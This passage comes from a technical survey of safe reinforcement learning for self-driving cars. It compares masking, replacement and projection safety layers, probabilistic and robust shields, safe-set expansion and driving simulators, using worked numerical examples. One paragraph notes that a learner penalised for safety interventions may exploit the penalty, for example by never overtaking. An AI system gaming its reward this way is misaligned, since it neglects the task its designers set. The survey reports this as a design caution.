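where *a*<sub>min</sub> and *s*<sub>min</sub> are the lower ends of the full and safe ranges. Suppose a car in the middle lane has vehicles on both sides. It can turn its front wheels by up to 1° either way, but only angles up to 0.4° are safe. A proposal of 0.5° then becomes 0.2°. The method requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the left lane is free and only the right is occupied, the safe range might run from 1° left to 0.4° right, but the method can use only the part within 0.4° of the centre. It would rule out exactly the move to the left that the car could safely make.

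### Replacement

Replacement leaves a verified proposal alone and otherwise executes a substitute ψ(*s*):

executed action = *a* if φ(*s*, *a*) = 1, and ψ(*s*) otherwise

The substitute can be a random draw from the safe action set or a fail-safe manoeuvre. In the lorry example, half of all proposals are to pull out, and all of these fail verification. A random draw replaces them equally often with each of the two safe actions, so the probabilities become 0.55 for staying and 0.45 for dropping back. If dropping back is the fail-safe manoeuvre, it replaces all of them, and the probabilities become 0.3 for staying and 0.7 for dropping back.

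Drawing a safe action at random requires knowing the whole set of safe actions, or at least being able to sample from it, whereas a fail-safe manoeuvre requires only one safe action, which the car has already prepared. The fail-safe manoeuvre is therefore the only option when traffic is too complex to compute the set in time.

Some designs keep the substitute action closer to the policy's original choice. In one of the earliest shields, by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), the policy ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The method of Shao and colleagues (2021) samples new actions near the rejected one and executes the closest that passes the safety check. If none passes, it executes the fail-safe manoeuvre. They tested the method on motorway driving, among other tasks.

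### Projection

Projection searches for the safe action that changes the proposal least:

executed action = the action *â* that minimises dist(*a*, *â*), subject to φ(*s*, *â*) = 1

The distance is usually the ordinary difference between the two commands. Engineers mostly express the safety condition with a control barrier function or model predictive control.

With a barrier function, the calculation can be very short. If a car is travelling at 25 m/s, 54 metres behind one travelling at 20 m/s, and *h* is the gap minus the distance the rear car covers in two seconds, then *h* is 54 − 50 = 4 metres. If *h* may fall by at most 5% per decision, the limit here is 0.2 metres. With ten decisions a second, the gap will shrink by 0.5 metres before the next decision, so the two-second distance has to shrink by at least 0.3 metres. The car must therefore slow by at least 0.15 m/s in a tenth of a second,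 which means braking at 1.5 m/s² or more. Projection would change a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² to braking at 1.5 m/s², but would leave proposed braking at 3 m/s² unchanged.

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) applies this kind of projection to a simulated car that follows others and exchanges data with them by radio. The method starts from a rough model of the vehicle and learns the model's errors while driving. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical technique that also estimates its own uncertainty. The barrier condition allows for that uncertainty. In the example above, if the gap might shrink by 0.1 metres more than expected, the car has to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1.5. This extra margin shrinks as the model improves.

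The guarantee is probabilistic because the true error lies within the estimated bounds only with a chosen probability, such as 95%. When the brakes cannot satisfy the condition, the program violates it by as little as possible. Cheng and colleagues report that, in both car-following and pendulum balancing, the system stayed safe throughout learning and needed far fewer trials than other leading algorithms.

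Model predictive control plans several steps ahead. The solver searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the learner's proposal, keeps every predicted state safe, and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the car safe indefinitely. The car executes only the first action, then solves the problem again. If the solver finds no solution, the car follows the rest of the last sequence that worked. Traffic makes this difficult because the safe end region moves with the other vehicles. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles while keeping the safety guarantee.

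### How each method distorts exploration

Every correction changes the mix of actions the learner tries. Suppose the car in the middle lane samples steering angles evenly between 1° left and 1° right, but only angles up to 0.4° in either direction are safe. Then 60% of its proposals fail the check.

Projection sends 30% of all actions to exactly 0.4° left and another 30% to exactly 0.4° right, with the remaining 40% spread in between. The learner thus gets most of its experience at the limit of what is safe and much less with gentle steering. Operating at the limit also often leads to a state with a much smaller safe action set. Krasowski and colleagues found that a few unsafe proposals in a row could quickly reduce the set to almost nothing. They suggest projecting to a point inside the boundary, with a margin that the system learns.

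Random replacement swaps the 60% of actions that fail verification for actions drawn evenly from the safe range. This encourages exploration, but it also makes the car act more randomly than the policy intended, so the car makes less use of what it has already learned. With fail-safe replacement, the same manoeuvre makes up 60% of the experience. If that manoeuvre is braking, the car learns little about others, such as overtaking.

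Masking distorts exploration least. In the steering example, the squeezed proposals are still spread evenly, just over a narrower range. However, masking changes even safe proposals, for example from 0.3° to 0.12°.

### Which action to learn from

Suppose the policy proposes pulling out, the safety layer keeps the car behind the lorry instead, and the reward is 0.3. The learner can record this reward under either action.

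If the learner records the action it proposed, it learns that pulling out in this state earns a reward of 0.3. This is correct for a car with a safety layer, because the layer keeps the car in its lane when the learner proposes pulling out. But the learner doesn't find out that the proposal was dangerous, which matters if engineers later remove the layer.

Recording the executed action accurately captures what happened on the road, but the policy did not choose that action. On-policy algorithms such as PPO are designed for data that comes only from the current policy, and data from another source can bias their updates. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions the policy did not choose, so recording the executed action suits them better.

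Cheng and colleagues argue that the learner should learn from what the car actually did. If a policy's action would drive the car into an obstacle and the barrier function steers it around, the next update should improve on the detour, because improving on the original action would keep the learner exploring near a collision. In their method, each new policy therefore starts from the previous policy plus all the corrections made so far. A neural network can learn to approximate those corrections, so that many actions are already safe before they reach the solver.

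A third possibility is to record the proposed action and subtract a penalty whenever the safety layer intervenes. With a penalty of 0.2, pulling out at the wrong moment earns 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the policy gradually stops proposing it. For projection, the penalty can grow with the size of the correction. Unlike the crash penalty, this one doesn't require an accident, and the learner receives it often enough to learn from it. However, Krasowski and colleagues warn that the learner may exploit the penalty or neglect its task. For example, a car could avoid all interventions by never trying to overtake.

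### Comparing the methods on a pendulum and a quadrotor

Krasowski and colleagues (2023) compared the three methods on two standard control tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum, and holding a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) steady as it flew in a vertical plane under random disturbances. The five learning set-ups were TD3, SAC, DQN, PPO with continuous actions, and PPO with discrete actions. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds and used the same set of safe states for all the methods.

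None of the three methods violated a safety constraint, whereas the unprotected algorithms did during training, even after their performance had levelled off. On the quadrotor, the harder task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward of the three methods and needed clearly fewer interventions.

Adding a penalty for interventions produced the highest rewards and the fewest interventions for both replacement and projection. The rewards exceeded the average of the unprotected algorithms, and a constant penalty was enough. Learning from the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement, probably because a random substitute is often far from any action the policy would have chosen. The harm was greatest with PPO, as expected of an on-policy algorithm.

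Unlike driving, the pendulum and quadrotor tasks involve no traffic, and their set of safe states is fixed, so the researchers could compute it in advance. Krasowski and colleagues expect the results to carry over to real systems because engineers often verify such systems with similarly simple models, but they also call for tests on more complex tasks. The comparison is least conclusive about masking with continuous actions, which they tested only in the restrictive form that needs a common centre.

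The few comparisons on driving tasks in their survey do not establish how the methods rank. In a study of adaptive cruise control by Brosowsky and colleagues (2021), the agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. Wang (2022) found that a masked policy reached its goal less often than one with projection, possibly because the masked policy had only three actions to choose from.

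### Passing gradients through the safety layer

Most learning algorithms treat the safety layer as part of the environment and learn its effect by trial and error. A newer approach calculates that effect directly. In a differentiable simulator, a program can compute how a small change in an action would change the reward. The learner uses this quantity, called the gradient, to decide which way to adjust its policy. Walter and colleagues (2025) developed the first safety layers suited to this kind of learning.

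The learner needs the gradient with respect to the action it proposed, while the simulator supplies the gradient with respect to the action the car executed. The chain rule connects them:

∂*r*/∂*a* = (∂*r*/∂*a*′) × (∂*a*′/∂*a*)

where *r* is the reward, *a* the proposed action and *a*′ the executed one. Projection causes trouble in the last factor. In the car-following example, the layer changes every proposal above −1.5 m/s² to exactly −1.5. Lowering a proposal from 1 to 0.9 m/s² makes no difference to what the car does, so the last factor is zero and the learner receives no signal. With several controls, such as steering and acceleration together, only the part of the signal that points straight at the boundary disappears.

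Walter and colleagues restore the signal by adding a term to the quantity that the learner minimises:

*c* × ‖*a*′ − *a*‖²

The penalty is the square of the correction multiplied by a small constant. If the learner proposes 1 m/s², the correction is 2.5 m/s² and its square is 6.25. If it proposes 0.9 m/s², the square is 5.76, so the learner now has a reason to propose harder braking.

They also adapted the ray mask, which moves every action along a straight line towards the centre of the safe action set. It works for any convex set (one without dents or holes), so it doesn't need a common centre. Some signal always passes through the mask, but the simplest form of the mask weakens it. In the steering example, the signal would be 40% as strong, because the safe range is 40% as wide as the full one.

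The tests covered a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system, with ten runs of each configuration. On the quadrotor, the gradient-based learner's average return was −157 without protection, −333 with plain projection and −251 with the ray mask (closer to zero is better). With the added term, projection matched unprotected training. On the pendulum, the term reduced the number of runs that never converged from two to one, which was also the number without protection.

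The same safety layers affected conventional algorithms very differently. PPO's score on the quadrotor improved from −1,710 to about −400, because staying safe and staying balanced are nearly the same task there. Adding projection lowered SAC's score on the pendulum from −14 to −1,083. A safety layer that helps one learner can therefore severely degrade another's performance, so engineers have to test the combination they intend to use.

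On the pendulum, training with projection took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long as training without it, and training with the ray mask took 7.5 to 9.9 times as long. Walter and colleagues think specialised solvers could shorten training. None of their tasks involved driving, where the set of safe actions changes whenever the traffic moves.

### Shields that allow a bounded risk

A hard shield blocks every action that could lead to a collision, however improbable. If the model assigns even a tiny probability to each surrounding driver swerving without warning, the shield leaves hardly any actions available. Probabilistic shields instead keep the risk of collision below a chosen limit.

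A simple shield compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if it raises the risk by more than a set factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that these older shields do not guarantee any overall level of safety. Suppose the risk limit for a trip is 2%, and even the most careful driving carries a risk of 1%. A shield that blocks only actions that would double the remaining risk will allow an early action that adds 0.1 percentage points, then another, and twenty such actions bring the total to about 3%.

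Heck and colleagues also proved that no shield can keep every policy within such a limit without ever interfering with a safe policy. For example, suppose a car will reach one of two junctions, each with a probability of one half, and the limit on crash risk for the trip is 1%. At either junction, a bold turn has a 2% risk of a crash and a cautious turn has none. A policy that is bold at only one junction has a total risk of 1% and is safe, while a policy that is bold at both has a total risk of 2% and is unsafe. When the car reaches a junction and proposes the bold turn, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the other junction. Blocking the turn may therefore interfere with a safe policy, but allowing bold turns at both junctions would admit an unsafe one.

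Designers therefore have to choose between allowing every safe policy and guaranteeing that the learner stays within the risk limit. An "optimistic" shield blocks an action only once the risks taken so far prove that the policy is unsafe, so it never interferes with a safe policy but can let the learner exceed the limit. A "pessimistic" shield counts the worst-case risk for every situation that did not arise. This keeps the learner within the limit, but in the experiments the shield was no more permissive than a hard shield.

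For a more useful compromise, Heck and colleagues build the shield gradually. At first it allows only the safest actions. After each run, they add actions the policy would have taken, provided that the total risk stays within the limit even if the policy takes every risk the shield allows. In the two-junction example, whichever bold turn comes up first is allowed and the other stays blocked. They wait until the run is over because updating the shield during a run can break the guarantee.

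They tested the new shield on grid-navigation and power-management tasks. In a drone-delivery task with 87,000 states, an agent that pursued only its reward reached a dangerous state in 91% of runs. With the risk limit set at 20%, a hard shield allowed 16% of the agent's choices, while the new shield allowed 73% and kept the risk just under 20%. One of the older shields also did well on this task, allowing 92% of choices at a risk of 14%. But on the power-management task, when the limit was 1%, it allowed every choice and the risk was 48%.

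The new shield answered at least 700 queries a second, far more than a car making ten decisions a second needs. For driving, the model is harder to provide, because it must list every state and the exact probability of every transition.

### Shields for uncertain or unknown models

Engineers have to estimate the probability that another driver will give way using recordings, and a shield that treats this estimate as exact can be wrong. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true probability with high confidence. The shield then uses the worst value in every interval.

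If recordings show 100 merges of a certain type and no collisions, the simple estimate of the collision probability is zero, but the 95% interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use extends to 3.6%. With 1,000 collision-free merges the upper end falls to 0.37%, and with 10,000 to 0.04%. A shield with a 1% limit would therefore reject this merge after 100 recordings and could accept it after 1,000. To be equally confident about all the probabilities in a model at once, engineers need wider intervals and more data.

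The shield keeps a budget of the risk still allowed. If the limit for a trip is 1% and a merge has a worst-case risk of 0.4%, about 0.6% remains for the rest of the trip. The policy can use this budget where it gains most. For finite models, the shield provably blocks every unsafe policy and allows every policy that is safe under the worst case. This is consistent with the result about the two junctions, because here the policy has to specify in advance how it will divide its budget between them.

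In tests on media streaming, a grid world and a version of Pac-Man, these shields met the required level of safety, while shields built on simple estimates often missed it when data was limited. With very little data, the uncertainty was too large to build a robust shield. The tests used up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action, and recordings of ordinary traffic would rarely contain that many samples of dangerous situations.

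*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses no model of the environment. The learner trains a second network, called a cost critic, to predict how much harm will follow from each action. If the policy's plan would exceed the risk budget, the shield sometimes substitutes the action with the lowest predicted risk. Suppose the plan has a predicted risk of 3%, the safest action 0.5%, and the budget is 1%. The car then takes the safest action 80% of the time, which brings the average risk down to 1%. The method works with continuous actions, but its guarantee covers only the average over many runs and depends on the critic's accuracy. Early in training the critic has data on few accidents, so on a real road the protection would be weakest when the policy is at its worst.

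### Shields over whole manoeuvres

A hard shield verifies a fail-safe manoeuvre along with each action, but many probabilistic shields check only one or a few steps ahead. These shields may let a car accelerate towards a green light even though it could not stop in time if the light changed.

Probabilistic logic shields are of this short-sighted type. They multiply the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, and then rescale:

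π′(*a*|*s*) = P(safe|*s*, *a*) π(*a*|*s*) / Σ P(safe|*s*, *b*) π(*b*|*s*)

The sum runs over all actions *b*. If pulling out from behind the lorry is safe with probability 0.2, staying with 0.9 and dropping back with 1, their original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.18, 0.47 and 0.35. When every safety probability is 0 or 1, the formula gives the same result as masking. Otherwise the risky action remains possible but becomes less likely.

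*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to whole manoeuvres, called options. A manoeuvre is safe only if every step is safe, so its probability of being safe is the product of the steps' probabilities, averaged over the ways the manoeuvre could unfold. A two-second lane change consists of 20 decisions, so if each is safe with probability 0.99, the whole lane change is safe with a probability of only 0.82. The system learns these probabilities from experience, without a model of how the traffic moves.

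The test took place in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had to reach a destination while avoiding pedestrians, who occupied the shortest route during school hours. It chose between four manoeuvres, each taking it to the next junction in one direction. On the larger map, which also had a forbidden zone, the shield reduced violations by 87% compared with an unshielded agent that used the same manoeuvres. An agent with the ordinary one-step shield had few violations there but never learned to reach the destination.

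On a smaller map, the agent repeated its previous move 30% of the time, whatever action it chose, somewhat like a car that cannot stop at once. Both shielded agents learned the task, and the manoeuvre-level shield had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield. When the system learned its safety estimates before training the policy, the reduction was 98%. But those estimates require data from earlier drives, which would need their own safeguards on a real road.

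This test is closer to driving than a pendulum is, but it is still much simpler than driving on a real road because the agent moves from cell to cell, the sensors make no errors, and the researchers defined the manoeuvres by hand. Ascari and colleagues suggest CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, as a natural next test.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on the type of action, the model available and the time for each decision.

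| Situation | Suitable method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A few distinct manoeuvres, such as keeping or changing lane | Masking | One check for every manoeuvre at each decision |
| Continuous steering and acceleration, little computing time | Replacement with a fail-safe manoeuvre | Less varied experience for the learner |
| Continuous actions and a safe action set that is easy to sample | Random replacement | Computing the set |
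| An existing barrier function or predictive controller | Projection with a penalty | An optimisation problem at each decision |
| A differentiable simulator | Projection with the added term, or a ray mask | Training that takes several times as long |
| Finite model with probabilities estimated from data | Robust probabilistic shield | Large samples for every state and action |
| No model | Shield with a learned cost critic | A guarantee only as good as the critic |

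Computing time alone can determine which method to use. A car that makes ten decisions a second has 100 milliseconds for each. If each check takes 10 milliseconds and the checks run one after another, masking 12 manoeuvres takes 120 milliseconds, which is too long, while fail-safe replacement needs only one check. Projection is less predictable. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave the solver without a solution, so projection needs a fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve. They advise against projection unless the engineers already have a barrier function or predictive controller to build on.

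For a first system on motorways, masking a handful of manoeuvres is the easiest approach to justify, because the check can verify each manoeuvre as a whole and exploration stays close to the policy's own choices. The three-action policy in Wang's comparison suggests that the set of manoeuvres should not be too coarse. Where the policy controls steering and acceleration directly, fail-safe replacement with a penalty for interventions is a sensible starting point. It was among the best performers in the 2023 benchmark, and a car with online verification already has the fail-safe manoeuvre this method needs.

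## Starting from a small safe set and enlarging it

Engineers often lack the complete model that a hard guarantee requires. They may know only that a few actions or controllers are safe. For example, a test car has taken a bend at 15 m/s without trouble, but nobody knows how much faster it could safely go. Safe-set expansion starts from the actions or controllers known to be safe and uses measurements to add others.

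The learner works in a loop. At first it stays inside the known safe set and measures a safety margin, a number that is positive when the car is safe. From these measurements it estimates the margins of nearby actions it has not tried, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. An action joins the safe set only if it passes a pessimistic test:

μ(*a*) − βσ(*a*) > 0

Here μ(*a*) is the estimated margin of action *a*, σ(*a*) is the standard deviation of that estimate, and β sets how cautious the test is. The learner then tries one of the new actions, measures its margin and repeats the process.

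### Raising the speed through a bend

Suppose the test car is alone on a closed track. Its margin is the distance between its outer wheels and the edge of the track, minus a half-metre reserve. At 15 m/s the margin is 1.5 metres.

The usual tool for estimating the margin at other speeds is a Gaussian process, which treats the margin as an unknown smooth curve. The engineers specify in advance how far the curve typically strays from zero (here 1 metre) and how quickly it can change. They express the second assumption as a length scale, here 5 m/s. The correlation between the margins at speeds *v* and *w* is then

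*k* = exp(−(*v* − *w*)² / (2 × 5²))

After one exact measurement of 1.5 metres, the estimate at another speed is 1.5*k* metres, with a standard deviation of √(1 − *k*²) metres. With β = 2, the test gives these results:

| Speed | Estimated margin | Twice the standard deviation | Pessimistic margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.4 m | 1.1 m |
| 17 m/s | 1.4 m | 0.8 m | 0.6 m |
| 18 m/s | 1.3 m | 1.1 m | 0.2 m |
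| 19 m/s | 1.1 m | 1.4 m | −0.3 m |

The car may try 18 m/s but not 19, although 19 is probably safe too. Suppose it drives at 18 m/s and measures a margin of 0.9 metres. Based on both measurements, the estimated margin at 19 m/s is 0.65 metres with a standard deviation of 0.10, so 19 m/s now passes. At 20 m/s the estimate is 0.42 metres with a standard deviation of 0.24, so 20 m/s just fails. The second increase is therefore only 1 m/s, compared with 3 m/s for the first.

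With β = 2, an action that only just passes has about a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, even if the statistical model is right. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten such actions is unsafe is about one in five.

### Checking the way back

An action can pass this test and still lead to a state with no safe way out. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore also required that the learner visit a new state only if it could get there through safe states and return through safe states to the set it already knew.

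Their theory also limits how fast the margin can change between neighbouring states. If the pessimistic margin at 15 m/s is 1.4 metres and can fall by at most 0.4 metres for each extra metre per second, every speed up to 18.5 m/s is safe. The learner visits the most uncertain of the permitted states whose measurement could enlarge the safe set.

They tested the method on a simulated rover, using real terrain maps of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30°, and the learner counted anything above 25° as unsafe. It explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach without attempting an unsafe move. A version that did not check that it could get back soon got stuck. Another checked that it could get back but ignored the slopes, and tried to cross the rim of a crater. A third was safe but did not look for measurements that would enlarge the safe set, and it covered only a small part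 of the area in the same number of steps.

Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the learner never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds the whole safely reachable region. But the proof requires a much wider safety margin than the experiments used. At the hundredth measurement, with a 5% allowed chance of failure, the required margin is several hundred standard deviations, which would rule out almost any new step. The experiments instead used a small, fixed number of standard deviations, which is meant to keep each step safe rather than the whole run.

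Mapping the whole safe region is wasteful when the learner needs only part of it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) presents an add-on for learners that have no safety rules of their own. The learner proposes an action. If the add-on does not yet know whether that action is safe, it measures only those safe actions that help it find out. It stops measuring when the proposed action passes the pessimistic test, or when even an optimistic estimate excludes it from the safe set.

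On maps of Mars, the add-on needed 30% as many measurements as the 2016 method to find a first safe path to a goal. A rival method needed 38% and kept the cost of the exploration route much lower. However, it took about five times as much computing per step as the 2016 method and could not guarantee finding a path.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, proved that a constraint for one particular policy only has to exclude the unsafe actions that this policy would prefer to the best safe one. If the policy would always prefer a safe action to full steering lock at 30 m/s, the constraint does not need to exclude full lock. In a test on a toy hovercraft, the learned constraint missed 43% of the safe set, yet the resulting actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2% of the available range on average. However, the hovercraft failed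 four times during training, so this method suits a simulator better than a real car.

### Enlarging the region from which a controller can recover

A driving policy acts continually, so the safety of an exploratory action depends on whether the policy can recover afterwards, for example by returning the car to a reasonable speed in the middle of the lane. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) start with a controller that can recover from a small set of states, called its region of attraction, and enlarge that region.

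The method uses a Lyapunov function, which gives every state a number that is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like height above the bottom of a bowl. If the policy lowers this number at every step from every state below a certain level, a car that starts below that level stays below it and eventually reaches the goal. Since the model of the car is uncertain, even the worst plausible next state must have a lower number than the current state.

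As a simplified example, let the number be the squared distance from the lane centre. A car half a metre off centre has a value of 0.25. If the model predicts a distance of 0.4 metres after the next step, give or take 0.05, the worst case is 0.45² ≈ 0.20, which is below 0.25, so the state passes. If the uncertainty is 0.15 metres, the worst case is 0.55² ≈ 0.30, which is above 0.25, so the state fails until the learner has better data.

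The learner tries the actions whose outcomes are most uncertain, provided that their worst outcome stays inside the safe region. It then updates the model, improves the policy and recomputes the region. If the new region is smaller, the learner can go back to the old policy, which is still safe there.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum. The initial controller came from a model that ignored friction and underestimated the mass. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown, control had improved greatly, and the pendulum had never fallen. But the method checks states on a grid, so the computation required rises steeply with each additional variable.

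### Unknown dynamics

The rover had a model of where each move would take it and had to learn only whether the move was safe. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) considers a system whose motion is unknown and partly random. The learner needs only one safe control to start, where a control is a plan of inputs for a whole run. It repeats each control many times to estimate how the system moves, how likely the system is to be in the safe region at each moment, and how likely the run is to end where the system can return to its starting conditions.

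If the tolerance is 10%, the pessimistic estimate of safety must be at least 0.9 throughout the run. At β = 2, an estimate of 0.97 passes if its standard deviation is 0.02 but fails if it is 0.05. The test applies to each moment separately, so the chance of leaving the safe region at some point in a run can exceed 10%.

The experiment simulated an object moving across a plane with a zone of strong disturbances. With the 10% tolerance, the learner tried a narrow range of controls, and its predictions of safety across all controls had a mean squared error of 0.70, compared with 0.002 without safety limits. The number of repetitions is another drawback. In one case, Brogat-Motte and colleagues assume that each control is repeated on the order of the cube of the number of controls tried. Ignoring constant factors, ten controls would require about 1,000 runs each, which is easy in a simulator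 but expensive on a test track.

### Larger problems

Methods that keep an explicit safe set of policies work only for controllers with a few adjustable numbers. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) avoids listing the set. It trains several models of how the system moves and allows a policy only if its expected penalty for unsafe behavior stays within a limit under the most pessimistic model. Training first rewards the policy for visiting situations where the models disagree, because data from there enlarge the safe set fastest, and later rewards it for the actual task.

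On a simulated pendulum and a simulated cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), the learner incurred no safety penalties, while a version that relied on the average prediction did. As and colleagues then trained a simulated robot to navigate from camera images. It broke the safety limit far less than the methods they compared it with, but earned slightly less reward than one of them.

A neural network with random initial weights gives no usable estimate of what is safe, so the first 200,000 steps of data collection ran without enforcing safety. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, that is over five hours of driving, which would have to be done in a simulator or under close supervision. The limit also applies to the expected total cost of a run, so it can permit an occasional collision.

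### Separate data for enlarging and certifying

A learner that searches for a larger safe set can choose an unsafe one by chance. Suppose it considers 100 candidate sets that are all slightly unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of looking safe in the data. About five will look safe, and the learner will choose one of them. Testing the chosen set on the same data won't reveal the error, because the set was chosen for looking safe in that data.

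In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) therefore build a candidate set from "grow" data and test it on separate "certify" data. If the candidate passes, we can say with a chosen level of confidence that suitable actions can keep the system inside the set for a given number of steps with at least a stated probability. The safety layer adopts only candidates that pass, and each new candidate needs fresh certification data.

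The certification runs must start from fresh resets and follow a policy fixed in advance, and the learner may not train on them. Their policy may not depend on the current safety layer, so on a real vehicle some other protection would have to keep these runs safe.

The researchers tested the method on a modified Mountain Car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With the learning algorithm DQN, the safety layer raised the number of runs with no unsafe steps from 9 to 30 out of 30, and the number that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With SARSA, another learning algorithm, all 30 runs also became safe, but the number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute this drop to the layer blocking the bold movements that build momentum. The problem had only two state variables and three actions, far fewer than driving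 in traffic involves.

### Racing cars

Racing suits safe-set expansion because going faster means approaching a physical limit that nobody knows exactly. Wischnewski and colleagues (2019) worked on getting an autonomous racing car to approach its handling limit safely. Their work is among the methods that As and colleagues describe as gradually enlarging a safe set, and they credit these methods with safe, data-efficient learning in the real world.

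Small-scale racing cars usually learn in simulation because most training methods let them crash. *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing* (Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht, 2023) describes an exception, in which Bosello and colleagues trained a policy on a physical vehicle. A supervisor estimated the time to a collision and reversed the vehicle when it became too short. In three hours, the vehicle learned to drive around a simple circular track at a fixed speed. Evans and colleagues consider time to collision too crude for high speeds, at which the supervisor must distinguish precisely between safe and unsafe states.

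One supervisor uses a model of the car and a map of the track to compute, before training, all the states from which the car can keep avoiding the barriers without skidding. During training, it replaces any action that would take the car outside this set. In a simulator for one-tenth-scale cars, it kept even a worst-case driver safe on four tracks at up to 6 m/s. A policy trained under it needed only 10,000 steps. Policies trained this way lapped more slowly than conventionally trained ones but completed their runs more often.

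The model supplies this supervisor's whole safe set at the start, so the supervisor does not enlarge it. If the model assumes too much grip, the set includes speeds at which the real car would slide. Safe-set expansion could find the usable grip by measurement, but it would take many cautious laps.

### Where enlargement fails

The pessimistic test can approve unsafe actions if it assumes too much smoothness. In the bend example, doubling the length scale to 10 m/s would let a single measurement at 15 m/s approve 21 m/s. If the tyres lose their grip at 20 m/s, the car could leave the track on its first attempt to go faster. A length scale that is too short is safe but requires more test drives.

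Measurements at low speed may reveal little about how suddenly the tyres will lose grip, so engineers need other evidence to set the length scale. In their 2019 Mars experiment, Turchetta and colleagues tuned these settings using 1,000 noisy measurements from each map, similar to what satellite images might provide. Brogat-Motte and colleagues suggest assuming less smoothness when in doubt, which slows exploration but preserves safety. Neither method helps with a real discontinuity, such as a patch of ice, where the safety margin can drop sharply from one point to the next.

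Even with the right smoothness assumption, the learner cannot reach a safe region if every route to it in small steps passes through unsafe ones. For example, a car can safely stay in either of two lanes but cannot safely keep straddling the line between them, so a learner that starts in one lane and gradually widens its range of permitted positions will never reach the other. The proofs that the learner explores fully cover only the region it can reach safely, so engineers would have to supply a second safe starting point or a verified lane change.

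Traffic is harder still, because other people's behaviour does not vary smoothly with what the car does. Suppose a learner merges into gaps of 3, 2.5 and then 2 seconds, and the drivers behind brake gently each time. At 1.8 seconds, the next driver may refuse to give way. That driver is also a different person, so the earlier measurements are little help in predicting the result. A pedestrian likewise either steps into the road or waits. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave such abrupt changes in interactions between pedestrians and vehicles to future work.

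Safe-set expansion is therefore best suited to properties of the car itself, such as grip and braking, which engineers can measure on an empty track. These measurements can then improve a safety check for traffic. For instance, if they show that the car always brakes harder than engineers had assumed, RSS would require a shorter following distance.

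## Building a simulator in which a car can learn

A simulator lets a learner practise around other drivers, who are absent from measurements taken on an empty track, but this practice is useful only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

### What a simulator has to supply

A learner needs a model of how its car moves, a road, sensor data or a substitute, other road users who react, and a score that becomes the reward. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator from the software company Applied Intuition that supplies all five. Its cars and cyclists move according to a bicycle model, which reduces a vehicle to one front and one rear wheel. For trucks, the model adds the sideways forces on the tyres. The roads come from two public datasets of real traffic and from five artificial towns. The policy receives the positions and speeds of other road users and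 the shape of the road as numbers rather than camera images.

To compute the score, the program checks whether the outlines of two road users overlap, whether a vehicle has crossed the edge of the road, and how far the vehicle's heading differs from the direction of its lane. It also compares heights so that a bridge overhead does not count as an obstacle. Each violation lowers the reward, and engineers can set the simulator to stop or remove the offending vehicle.

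Errors in any of these parts can become errors in the policy. If the simulated brakes achieve 8 m/s² and the real ones only 6, a policy driving at 30 m/s can learn to start braking 56 metres from a queue, when the real car needs 75 metres to stop. If the score counts only overlaps between the car and other objects, it does not penalise passing a cyclist at a distance of five centimetres.

### Why log replay misleads a learner

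The easiest way to fill a simulated road is log replay, in which recorded traffic moves as it did originally, whatever the learner does. Suppose a recording shows a car driving at a steady 25 m/s when another car cuts in 10 metres ahead at the same speed. A third car follows 20 metres behind the first. The driver in the recording kept going, but a learner in the same position more sensibly brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds to open up the gap.

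The car behind starts 20 metres back and still follows its recording. It gets 8 metres closer while the learner brakes and 8 metres closer every second after that, so it hits the learner's car 3.5 seconds after the braking began. The learner receives a crash penalty for braking when someone cut in. In closed-loop simulation, where the learner's actions change what others do, the driver behind might react after one second and brake equally hard. The gap would then shrink to 12 metres, without a collision.

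Replay can also reward bad driving. If the recorded driver signalled and a car in the next lane slowed down to make room, that car slows down at the same moment in every replay, even for a learner that cuts in without signalling.

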